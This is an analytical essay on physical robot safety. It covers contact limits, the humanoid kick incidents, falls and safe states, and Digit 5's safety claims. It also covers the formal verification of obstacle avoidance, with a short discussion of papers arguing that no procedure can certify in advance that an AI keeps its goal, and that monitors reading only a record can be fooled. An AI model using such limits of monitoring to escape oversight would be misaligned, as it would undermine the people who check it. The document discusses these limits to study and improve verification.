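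Compliant joints contain physical springs. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe several designs, including an arm for service robots with a spring and a damper in each joint. The damper is useful because a spring can release the energy it absorbs. Their own proposal achieves a similar effect in software, using a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as though it were lighter. In simulation, this allowed the arm to move faster within the ISO limits. Unlike a mechanical spring, though, this approach requires the controller to keep working during the collision.

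Weak motors reduce harm most after the first impact, when the arm may keep pressing. A shoulder motor that can produce 70 newton metres pushes with at most 100 N at a point 0.7 m along the arm. This is below the limit for squeezing a hand or chest, but above the limit for a face. The force is greater closer to the joint, reaching up to 350 N at 0.2 m, so the designer also has to make sure that fingers don't fit into the crook of the arm.

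All these measures are aimed at collisions, and there are no agreed limits for long, deliberate contact, such as when a robot helps someone out of a chair. Zanella and colleagues point out that prolonged loading can strain muscles and joints in ways that collision limits don't address. For a care-home robot, the lack of limits on prolonged contact may be a bigger gap than the missing data on eyes.

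### The cost in speed and payload

Zanella and colleagues calculated the speeds the limits would allow for a Franka Emika Panda, a fairly light research arm, with no gripper or load. If the robot could detect which part of the body it was about to hit, and that the part would not be trapped, the average speed limit would be about 2.2 m/s for a hand, 1.5 m/s for a chest and 0.22 m/s for a face. Most factory robots can't detect this, so their speed has to be set for the worst case. If any contact might be with a face, and the robot's mass is taken from the standard's simple estimate, the limit falls to 0.15 m/s everywhere. If the face might also be trapped, it falls to 0.10 m/s.

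The simple estimate of mass is usually too high, which makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, just as a straight arm is harder to push back than a bent one. In some postures the estimate is too low, so the speed limit is too high. A more exact calculation improves both speed and safety, but it requires knowing the direction of contact in advance.

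A robot limited to 0.10 m/s would be too slow for a factory, but many households could accept it. If it makes 20 round trips between a table and a counter one metre away, the 40 m of movement take nearly seven minutes, compared with less than half a minute at 1.5 m/s.

The limit on payload is the more serious one for a household robot. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg may touch a chest at 1.06 m/s when empty, but only at 0.69 m/s when carrying 5 kg of plates. The weak shoulder motor could hold at most about 10 kg at 0.7 m, and less in practice because it also has to hold up the arm. A robot that can lift a person out of a chair needs stronger motors, so it has to rely on sensors and software to keep people safe.

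### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show in Urumqi, in north-west China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reported that the robot was a Unitree G1 performing a programmed routine at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden. The organisers said the boy was not seriously hurt and did not need to go to hospital. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a spinning kick and gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kg). The news magazine 中国新闻周刊, in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reported that there was no rigid barrier and that many children were watching from close by.

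It is less clear who or what controlled the robot. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reported the parents' allegation that staff were operating it. This could fit Kowal's account, since an operator may have started a programmed routine by remote control, but the reports don't establish whether one did.

Distance was the most clearly missing limit. If the routine was programmed, the organisers could have known exactly where the foot would go, but that knowledge would not have protected a boy standing there. A barrier beyond the leg's reach would have protected him whether the kick was programmed, controlled by staff or caused by a malfunction.

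A limit on contact speed would also have protected him, but it would have made the spinning kick too slow for a show. If the leg had an effective mass of 5 kg, the formula would allow about 1 m/s against an adult's abdomen, and there is no established figure for a child's. The reports don't give the speed of the foot or establish whether the robot had a sensor that could have stopped it when a child came too close.

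Two other accidents in 中国新闻周刊's report also involved people standing too near. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator. A rope might have kept the children back in the other two cases. The Chengdu show needed a barrier strong enough to hold the robot, because a robot that leaves its path can walk through a rope.

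ISO 10218-2 did not apply to any of these shows, because it excludes places open to the public. An amusement-park manager told the magazine that the industry has no common standard and that nobody has said what distance is safe. Some operators keep the robot on a stage, and others put up a cordon and post someone to watch.

The calculation used for speed and separation monitoring shows why a person with a stop button is a poor substitute for a barrier. The person might take a second to react, and a child walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.6 m in that time, before the robot began to stop. Pressing the button could also cause an injury, because a humanoid that loses power mid-kick falls over.

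## Robots that fall when power is cut

A fixed robot arm has a simple safe state, which is a condition it can enter after a fault and stay in without hurting anyone. When someone presses the stop button, the motors lose power, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power while it is standing, so pressing the stop button can injure someone.

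Locking a robot's joints when power is cut doesn't ensure that it stays upright, just as a shop mannequin with stiff joints still needs a stand. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, which presents the findings of an IEEE study group on humanoids, Prather and Keller (2025) warn designers to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

### Why standing takes continuous control

An object stays up without help if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A table has a large support polygon, while a person standing on one foot has a polygon about the size of a shoe. A walking robot repeatedly moves its centre of mass outside the polygon and puts a foot down to catch itself, as people do.

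The simplest model of this is a weight on top of a stick. If the weight is at height *h* and has drifted a horizontal distance *x* from the point of support, gravity accelerates it further away at about

*a* = *gx*/*h*

The further a legged robot leans, the faster its fall accelerates, so a small error grows exponentially with a time constant of √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is gravitational acceleration. For a centre of mass 0.9 m up, that is about 0.3 seconds. If the robot starts at rest and 1 cm off balance, it will be about 10 cm off after 0.9 seconds unless something corrects it. Its controller therefore has to measure the lean and adjust the ankles, hips or feet many times a second, even when the robot is standing still.

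In the same model, a moving robot can come to rest by putting its foot a distance *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where its speed is just enough to carry it up over the foot. Engineers call this place the instantaneous capture point, and at 1 m/s it is 0.30 m ahead. Prather and Keller list it among the measures that a standard could use to judge how close a robot is to falling. Most such measures describe only the present moment, though, and a standard would also need a way to predict whether a robot's planned movements will make it fall.

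### The energy of a fall

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. If a 60 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.6 m, gravity supplies

*E* = *mgh* = 60 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 350 joules

The contact limits for industrial robots imply far less energy than this. The spring formula *F*²/2*k* turns the force limits for a short blow into these energies:

| Body part | Energy at the contact limit | How many times greater the fall is |
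|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.5 J | about 700 |
| Chest | 1.6 J | about 200 |
| Abdomen | 2.4 J | about 150 |
| Face | 0.03 J | about 12,500 |

The floor and the robot's own joints would absorb much of the 350 joules, but if even 1% reached a person underneath, it would exceed every pain limit in the table. If bruising takes roughly three times as much force as pain, it takes about nine times the energy, which for a chest is about 14 joules, or 4% of the fall's energy.

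The robot's weight is also dangerous after the impact. A 60 kg robot lying across someone's chest can press with up to 590 N, about four times the limit for a squeeze, and without power it can't get up. Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people among those it might trap.

These figures are bounds that can be calculated without predicting which way the robot will fall, but they are much too high. Making the robot smaller helps, but not enough. A 20 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.3 m still releases 59 joules, nearly 40 times the chest figure. A 23 kg load falling one metre from the robot's hands adds about 225 joules.

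### Alternatives to cutting the power

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. Prather and Keller sketch a finer scale for a robot's response to a fault. At level 0 the robot loses power, and at level 4 it always moves so that a collapse wouldn't endanger anyone.

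Instead of losing power and falling, the robot could first sit or kneel, after which it is stable and can switch off. This takes a second or two, during which the robot needs working leg motors, joint sensors and a computer. The energy is fairly easy to supply. One kilowatt for two seconds is 2,000 joules, or about 0.6 watt-hours, much less than a phone battery holds, so a small backup supply could cover a failure of the main battery. But the fault may be in something else the robot needs to sit down. A robot with a jammed knee motor can't bend that knee, and if the main software has crashed, a second computer has to take over and needs data on the robot's posture. The robot might also sit on a child standing behind it.

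A walking robot usually has to stop before it can sit. Stopping requires its balance controller, its sensors and a patch of firm, empty floor near the capture point, which is where it must step to come to rest. There may be no such patch on a staircase or next to a pushchair. The steps and arm movements that restore balance can also hit someone. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that has to swing out a leg to stay upright. Even with both feet on the ground, the robot has to keep balancing, so a fault can still make it fall.

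If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can try to make it less harmful. At level 2 of the scale, it curls up to take less space and cover its dangerous edges, regardless of where people are. At level 3, it first senses its surroundings, then plans the safest movement it can. This requires accurate information about where people are and motors that work during the short time when the robot can still control its fall. Even with both, the robot may have nowhere safe to fall in a crowd.

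A level 4 robot prepares for a fault before it happens, for instance by holding a pose from which it would fall away from the nearest person. The advantage is that nothing has to work after the fault. The method fails if the robot hasn't detected someone, or if people are standing on both sides of it.

Prather and Keller also suggest soft contact points, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. An airbag that absorbed all 350 joules over 20 cm would have to press with an average force of 1,750 N. Spreading that force over a large area might prevent a broken rib, but the force is far above any of the pain limits. A gantry that holds the robot from above could prevent the fall, but it would confine the robot to the space underneath.

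Keeping people out of a robot's reach protects them even if everything in the robot fails. Prather and Keller illustrate this with a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction, though they don't recommend it as a rule. For the average humanoid standing still, the zone covers about 8 m², before any allowance for outstretched arms.

The zone also needs a margin, because somebody may walk into it during the fall. A stiff pole 163 cm tall that starts from rest with a lean of 5° takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the ground, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time. Adding the robot's height gives about 3.5 m. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, arrived at a similar distance, 10 feet (about 3 m), from experience. Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* traces his caution to a humanoid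 that fell close to him.

A fence can keep people at the required distance without power, although people sometimes get past fences, as the die-cast operator did in 1984. Sensors take up less room than a fence, but they have to detect everyone who approaches.

The remaining option is a robot that doesn't need to balance. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays up with its power off, so after a fault it needs only its brakes. It can still tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load, drives over a kerb or brakes too hard. Suppose the edge of the base is 0.3 m in front of the centre of mass, which is 0.9 m up. The robot starts to tip when it brakes at more than *g* × 0.3/0.9, or 3.3 m/s², which is the rate needed to stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds. If a heavy battery in the base lowers the centre of mass to 0.4 m, the limit rises to 7.4 m/s². A maker can calculate and enforce these limits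 in advance. The robot can't climb stairs, but that hardly matters if its job is to clear tables in a care-home dining room.

### What the IEEE study group found

Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, calls stability the number one safety concern for humanoids. The study group he led spent 18 months looking for gaps in existing standards and found that the specialised robot standards all implicitly assume a fixed or statically stable base. ISO 13482, for example, includes instructions to minimise overturning and falling, but the stability tests it cites are for wheelchairs. R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, doesn't exclude legged robots, but the only cause of instability it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

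Prather and Keller's more important finding is that performance levels, which are based on an hourly failure rate, are a poor measure of balance. An hourly failure rate works well for a brake, which does much the same thing each time. Whether a robot keeps its balance depends on its posture, the floor and how hard somebody bumps into it, so it can fall even when every component is working. Prather and Keller think it is better to measure how often the robot succeeds at a given task. They want robot makers to borrow from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers dangers that can arise without a component failing.

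That would require agreed tests, and nobody had published any for humanoid balance. The group proposes several. A tester could push a standing robot and record the largest force it withstands, have it walk over slopes and obstacles, or load it with different weights. The tester could also make the robot fall deliberately and measure the force of impact and the pose it ends up in. Prather and Keller admit that the possible combinations of task, floor and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write. Nobody has shown that a robot that does well on such tests will also do well at work.

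Prather and Keller are less clear about how much certainty to demand. They say that a robot must be guaranteed to perform its task safely, and also that nobody can always guarantee its stability. These statements are compatible only if a robot can fall safely, so Prather and Keller also call for standards on how robots fall. A maker can't simply reuse the contact limits for industrial arms, which are meant for people who deliberately share a task with an arm on a stable base. They consider the limits for humanoids "completely unknown".

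The group doesn't want the lack of standards to block humanoids entirely, because engineers need experience using them around people. This is reasonable in a factory with trained staff and a fall zone, but it would be a poor reason to let children stand beside a robot at a show.

### The ISO draft and the Chinese standards

ISO is drafting an international standard, ISO 25785-1, to address these gaps. According to ISO, it covers self-balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, so it includes four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancers as well as humanoids. The floors they move on can vary in height. ISO plans a separate second part on building these robots into particular applications.

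The limit on public access would exclude a care home's dining room, though perhaps not its storeroom. Other exclusions cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, even in a closed factory, and robots that people ride or wear. Hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid are also excluded.

Publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense while nobody knows yet whether sitting, stepping or falling sideways works best, but it will leave assessors with more to judge.

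Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's State Administration for Market Regulation has already approved six standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They deal with other matters, namely general rules, perception of the environment, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing in simulation.

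The perception standard is a recommended one, meant to make different companies' products easier to compare. Its drafters included Unitree, which made the robot that kicked the boy in Urumqi. Judging by their subjects, none of the six standards is mainly about falling, although the one on motion control may deal with balance. Rules about falls would fit better in the mandatory standards on mechanical safety that China's industry ministry proposed in December 2026.

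### Agility's Digit 5

On 15 September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged humanoid for factories and warehouses that is due to ship in 2027. Agility says it can work near people without a barrier. All earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The barriers took up a lot of room, and an Agility executive said a warehouse couldn't have 150 robots with a plexiglass enclosure around each one.

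Agility had already run into the safe-state problem. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that an earlier Digit fell over when it lost communication with its external safety controller. Engineers then put a safety controller inside the robot, which can step in when the main software goes wrong, and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before cutting power. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the controller's safety functions correspond to performance level d. On the study group's argument, such a grade shows that the controller will rarely fail to order a stop, but not how often the robot will still be upright when the stop ends.

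Digit 5 adds sensors and software that detect people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Sitting is sensible because a seated robot doesn't have to balance and has a much shorter distance to fall.

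The company calls this cooperative safety, by which it means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. The claim doesn't cover handing things to people or touching them. Before the launch, Melonee Wise, then speaking for Agility, told Tech Briefs that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids.

Digit has to detect people from fairly far away. If it takes two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 m in that time. To be seated before the person comes within 1.6 m, roughly the height of an average humanoid, it has to detect them 4.8 m away. It can't do that with its own sensors if the person comes round a blind corner. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that could help by giving Digit information from beyond its own sensors. FORT also supplies a pendant that lets a person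 stop the robot.

There is little evidence so far that an outside assessor has checked all this. Claims Journal's launch report names no standard, certificate or assessor. NVIDIA, which makes Digit's safety computer, says that it and Agility plan to check Digit's software, AI components and cybersecurity in an NVIDIA inspection lab "before final third-party certification". They will use IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, the standards behind safety integrity levels and performance levels, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety functions. None of these three documents is specifically about balance. ISO 25785-1 is, but it is still a draft, which Agility is helping to write.

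Outside bodies have examined some of the parts. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, is inspecting NVIDIA's computer and related products to see whether they are ready for certification. Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, has certified a layer of NVIDIA's safety software to a standard for road vehicles. A certified computer can still run a program that classifies a crouching worker as a box. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace regulator, approved an earlier version of Digit. That approval came before Digit 5 and doesn't establish that the new robot can operate safely without a barrier.

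Critics doubt that the industry can supply the missing evidence soon. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind makers of self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. Koetsier adds that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will handle the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. Ars Technica, describing Brooks's views, reports that today's two-legged walking mechanisms can't meet the certification requirements for shared work areas in many jurisdictions. Brooks expects practical humanoids to use wheels.

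Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but they worked behind barriers. Those hours therefore provide evidence about lifting and walking, but little about how reliably Digit 5 detects people. Prather and Keller note that existing standards don't come close to setting a target success rate for detecting people. Agility accepts that far stronger evidence will be needed for shops and homes than for factories.

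The launch coverage also does not describe what happens when the robot itself is faulty. Sitting down when a person appears requires a working robot. An assessor would also want to see what Digit 5 does if it loses a knee motor, its main battery or its balance software in mid-stride while carrying a 23 kg load near a crash-test dummy.

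## What can be proved about a robot's behaviour

A trial with a crash-test dummy shows what a robot does after one fault, on one floor, at one point in its stride. A mathematical proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test. But logicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and some researchers argue that this limits our ability to certify machines.

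### No single test for every controller

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses it to check whether the second program will itself stop and then does the opposite, which would make the first program's answer wrong.

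In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can establish in advance that an AI system will keep the goal people gave it. They describe a system that runs another program, P, one instruction at a time. The system pursues its given goal while P is running and switches permanently to a different goal if P stops, so it keeps its goal for ever only if P never stops. A procedure that could correctly judge every system of this kind would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. No procedure can solve that problem, so no procedure can correctly judge all these systems.

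The same construction works for movement. A care-home robot could move its arm at 0.2 m/s while its computer runs the program P in the background, and swing it at 2 m/s if P ever stops. If P searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers, certifying that the arm will never swing at 2 m/s would require proving the conjecture.

Real robots don't meet all of the theorem's conditions, which include unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so if nothing outside disturbs it, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An engineer could in principle follow it until it repeated, but this helps very little in practice because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

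A time limit helps more because, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out, simulation can settle what their system will do over any fixed period. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 1.44 million in an eight-hour shift, which a computer can easily simulate. But their theorem assumes that the surroundings stay fixed, and a care home's surroundings change. If the robot had just one bumper switch, read at every decision, there would be 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of readings in a shift, which is a much bigger obstacle to checking every case by brute force than the halting problem.

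The most important condition is that the procedure must give a correct yes or no for every system. Certification doesn't require this, because a certifier can refuse a design that is too hard to analyse, and a maker can choose one that is easy. For example, the designer of the care-home robot could add a limiter that cuts any speed command above 0.25 m/s before it reaches the motors. If the limiter and motors work, the arm stays slow whether or not P stops, which can be proved in one line without mentioning P.

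Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that because complete certification in advance is impossible, people have to keep checking systems while they run. This conclusion is too strong for a speed limit, but it is persuasive for a goal such as tidying a room the way its owner would like, since nobody knows how to build a limiter for that.

### Undecidable motion

Undecidable questions can also arise about moving objects that contain no software. Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that a particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional field of forces can act as a universal computer. Miranda and Ramos proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) that a ball bouncing off the walls of a flat table can do the same if the walls have the right shape. Whether the ball ever reaches a particular part of the table can then depend on whether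 a program stops.

Moore's systems are unpredictable in a stronger sense than chaotic ones. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting position grows until the forecast is useless, so better measurement allows forecasts further ahead. In Moore's systems, there is no general method for answering "virtually any question" about the long run, even if the starting position is known exactly.

A robot maker is unlikely to run into limits of this kind, even if they are "inviolable", as David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025). A single particle can hold an unlimited amount of information only in the endless decimal places of its position and speed. A vibration that moves the particle by a nanometre scrambles everything beyond about the thirtieth binary digit of a position measured in metres. A physical machine can store information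 more robustly, as the robot's own computer does, but only a finite amount.

Bounded prediction still works on the billiard table. An ideal ball never leaves the table, and its speed never changes because it loses no energy when it bounces. An engineer could certify both facts without being able to predict whether the ball will ever reach the left-hand corner.

### The argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a more direct claim about certification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list itself.

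Hasan writes each decision of an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the safety rule. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length obey the rule. It follows that safe decisions can be arbitrarily complex. He proves that if a proof system never proves a falsehood and a computer can list its proofs, then for large enough *n* the system can't prove, for any particular *x*, that *x* obeys the rule and has a complexity greater than *n*.

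The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement. A program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the *x* it mentions. The program would need to contain only the proof system, which has a fixed length, and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. For large *n*, the program would be much shorter than *n* bits, so *x* would have a complexity below *n*, which contradicts the statement.

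Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every safe decision above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about a statement with two parts, one about safety and one about complexity, and the part about complexity may be the only one that can't be proved. Suppose the rule is that the arm's speed command must not exceed 0.25 m/s, and the input is a camera image full of random noise. A checker can't prove that the image has no shorter description, but whatever the image, it can prove that the command obeys the rule by reading one number.

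As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each decision come with its own proof of safety. That would be useful, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because a safe decision that had no proof could not meet this requirement.

### Proving that a robot avoids obstacles

Formal verification means proving that every possible run of a system, or of a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys its use in robotics and argues that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots.

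In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues modelled wheeled robots that use the dynamic window algorithm to steer round obstacles. The model combines the robot's continuous motion with the decisions it makes at separate moments. They proved their results with KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof and carried out 85% of the steps automatically.

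In each control cycle, the robot in the model may brake, stay stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate. It may accelerate only if every obstacle is far enough away. The model leaves the choice of curve open, so the proof covers any route planner that respects the distance rule. People can walk in any direction and turn at any time, up to a top speed *V*.

Mitsch and colleagues proved several kinds of safety. Static safety means that the robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. Passive safety means that the robot never touches anything while moving. As with the limits in the standards, people can still walk into the robot once it has stopped.

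The distance rule comes from the worst case, in which the robot starts to accelerate just as someone turns towards it. Let *v* be the robot's speed, *A* its acceleration, *b* its braking rate and *ε* the longest time between decisions. During that time the robot covers *vε* + *Aε*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *Aε*. It then brakes, which takes a further (*v* + *Aε*)²/2*b*. Added together and rearranged, these give the distance *d* required for static safety:

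*d* > *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

The whole manoeuvre lasts *ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*, and a person can come closer at speed *V* throughout. Passive safety therefore requires

*d* > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *V*))

Suppose the care-home robot travels at 1 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.41 m to stop before hitting a wall, and stopping takes 0.65 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.04 m in that time, so the robot needs 1.45 m to be passively safe. The separation distance in the standards is based on much the same reasoning, but the proof also covers curved paths and any number of decisions.

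A proof covers only the statement proved. The paper's table of example distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones. For a robot and a person both moving at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the table gives 0.61 m, but the proved formula gives 1.70 m. KeYmaera checked only the formula, and an engineer who copied the distances from the table would build an unsafe robot.

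The formula covers one manoeuvre, and Mitsch and colleagues extend it to an unlimited future by induction. They prove that a moving robot always has more than *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* between itself and any obstacle. When the robot brakes, this required distance shrinks at a rate of *v* + *V*, which is also the fastest the gap can close, so the gap stays big enough. The robot accelerates only when the longer distance above is clear, which leaves enough room at the end of the cycle. If the condition holds at one decision, it therefore holds at the next and every later one. The halting theorem rules out a procedure that settles the unlimited future of every controller, but this proof covers only controllers that obey one rule.

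Passive safety still allows the robot to stop suddenly in front of someone carrying a hot drink. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves people enough room to stop as well. If a person takes half a second to react and slows down at 2 m/s², this adds 1.44 m, for a total of 2.89 m. They also proved that a robot with a limited field of view can be safe if it is always able to stop within the area it can see. Under that proof, whoever hits the robot from behind is responsible for the collision, which is reasonable in traffic but not when that person is a toddler.

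A robot that never moves meets all these requirements, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that theirs can reach a chosen point on an empty path and cross an intersection if the other vehicle keeps moving. If somebody stops in a doorway, that last condition isn't met, and the robot may wait indefinitely. To stay safe, the robot must also drive more slowly in tight spaces. In one of the paper's examples, where obstacles can move at 2 m/s, it isn't allowed to drive through a door at all.

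### Control barrier functions

Control engineers use a more general version of the same idea. They choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The states in which *h* is at least zero make up the safe set. The robot may use only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. This lets *h* fall quickly when the robot is well inside the safe set and more slowly as it approaches the edge, where *h* may not fall at all. If *h* starts positive, it can never become negative. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function if some available command satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set.

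For a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, *h* could be its distance from the wall minus 0.5 m. If the robot approaches at speed *u*, *h* falls at rate *u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ *αh*. With *α* set to 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 1.5 m away and up to 0.5 m/s at 0.75 m, and it may not move any closer at 0.5 m.

A planning program can output any speed, and a filter passes on the closest speed that the condition allows. In a version that Aaron Ames and colleagues published in 2016, the filter finds that speed by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. The robot therefore slows down smoothly instead of carrying on until an emergency stop.

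The requirement that a suitable command always exists is harder to meet around people. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 2*h* − 1.6. When the person is closer than 1.3 m, the robot has to back away, and at half a metre it has to reverse at 1.6 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, it can't back away, so this *h* doesn't guarantee safety. Passive safety avoids the problem by requiring only that the robot has stopped by the time any collision happens.

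The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a robot with ordinary brakes, the designer can define *h* as the gap minus the distance required in the induction, *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b*, because full braking keeps that difference from falling. A digital controller acts only at intervals, so the designer also needs a margin for what happens between decisions.

### Monitors that can override a controller

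These methods let a maker leave most of the robot's software unproved. A complicated program proposes each movement, and a small verified program checks it and takes over if the movement would break the rule.

Mitsch and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a tool that derives such a monitor from the proved model. In every control cycle, the monitor compares the latest readings with the previous ones. It can check whether the model allows the command, for example whether the robot accelerated only when the distance was safe. It can also check whether the world behaved as the model assumes. If a person moved faster than *V*, or the robot turned more than it should have, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. The monitor doesn't depend on how the planner works, which makes it attractive for controllers trained on data.

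Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if two situations leave the same record and only one of them is acceptable, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, a glass of paint thinner can look just like a glass of water to a camera, so the designer needs to add another source of information, such as a vapour sensor or a person to ask.

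### Safe-ROS

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor of this kind for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They used a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot from AgileX that runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software for connecting a robot's programs. Ordinary, unproved navigation software plans the route. A separate safety program reads a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Its one rule is to stop the robot at once if an obstacle comes within 5 cm.

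Benjumea and colleagues checked the safety program with a model checker, which goes through every possible run of a program. It confirmed that whenever the program records that the robot is too close to something, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also proved that the software between the navigation system and the wheels sends only zero-speed commands after a stop request, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. This second proof applies to a model of the software's logic, while the software itself is written in another language.

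The first result is weaker than the original requirement. "Immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker can't handle explicit times. The safety program also records the robot as stopped after it sends the stop command. It doesn't measure the wheels, so the proved statement would still be true if the brakes failed.

A robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within a 5 cm limit only if it is moving at 0.29 m/s or slower. From 1 m/s, it would need 35 cm.

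Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover errors in perception, delayed messages or motors that respond imperfectly, and don't establish that the robot as a whole is safe. The safety program shares its computer and lidar with the navigation system, although a final version should keep the two systems separate. They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot might stop next to a hazard.

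Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot must stop ten feet from a pedestrian. To follow it, the robot has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out the stop. Engineers may be able to verify each of these steps, but it is difficult to combine the results into one claim about the robot. The Safe-ROS proofs cover the decision and the relaying of the command.

Tests gave some evidence about the rest. In simulation, the safety program had to intervene several times, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep further from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. Benjumea and colleagues admit that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose an easy rule to try out the whole process, from written requirement to working robot, and want to move on to behaviour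 that a cut-off can't provide, such as driving back to the door.

### When an assumption fails

Every proof about a physical robot assumes something about the sensors, the brakes and the people nearby. Mitsch and colleagues used symbols for the assumed values, so a designer can substitute more cautious ones without redoing the proof. They also proved versions that allow for errors in measured position and speed, and for brakes that underperform.

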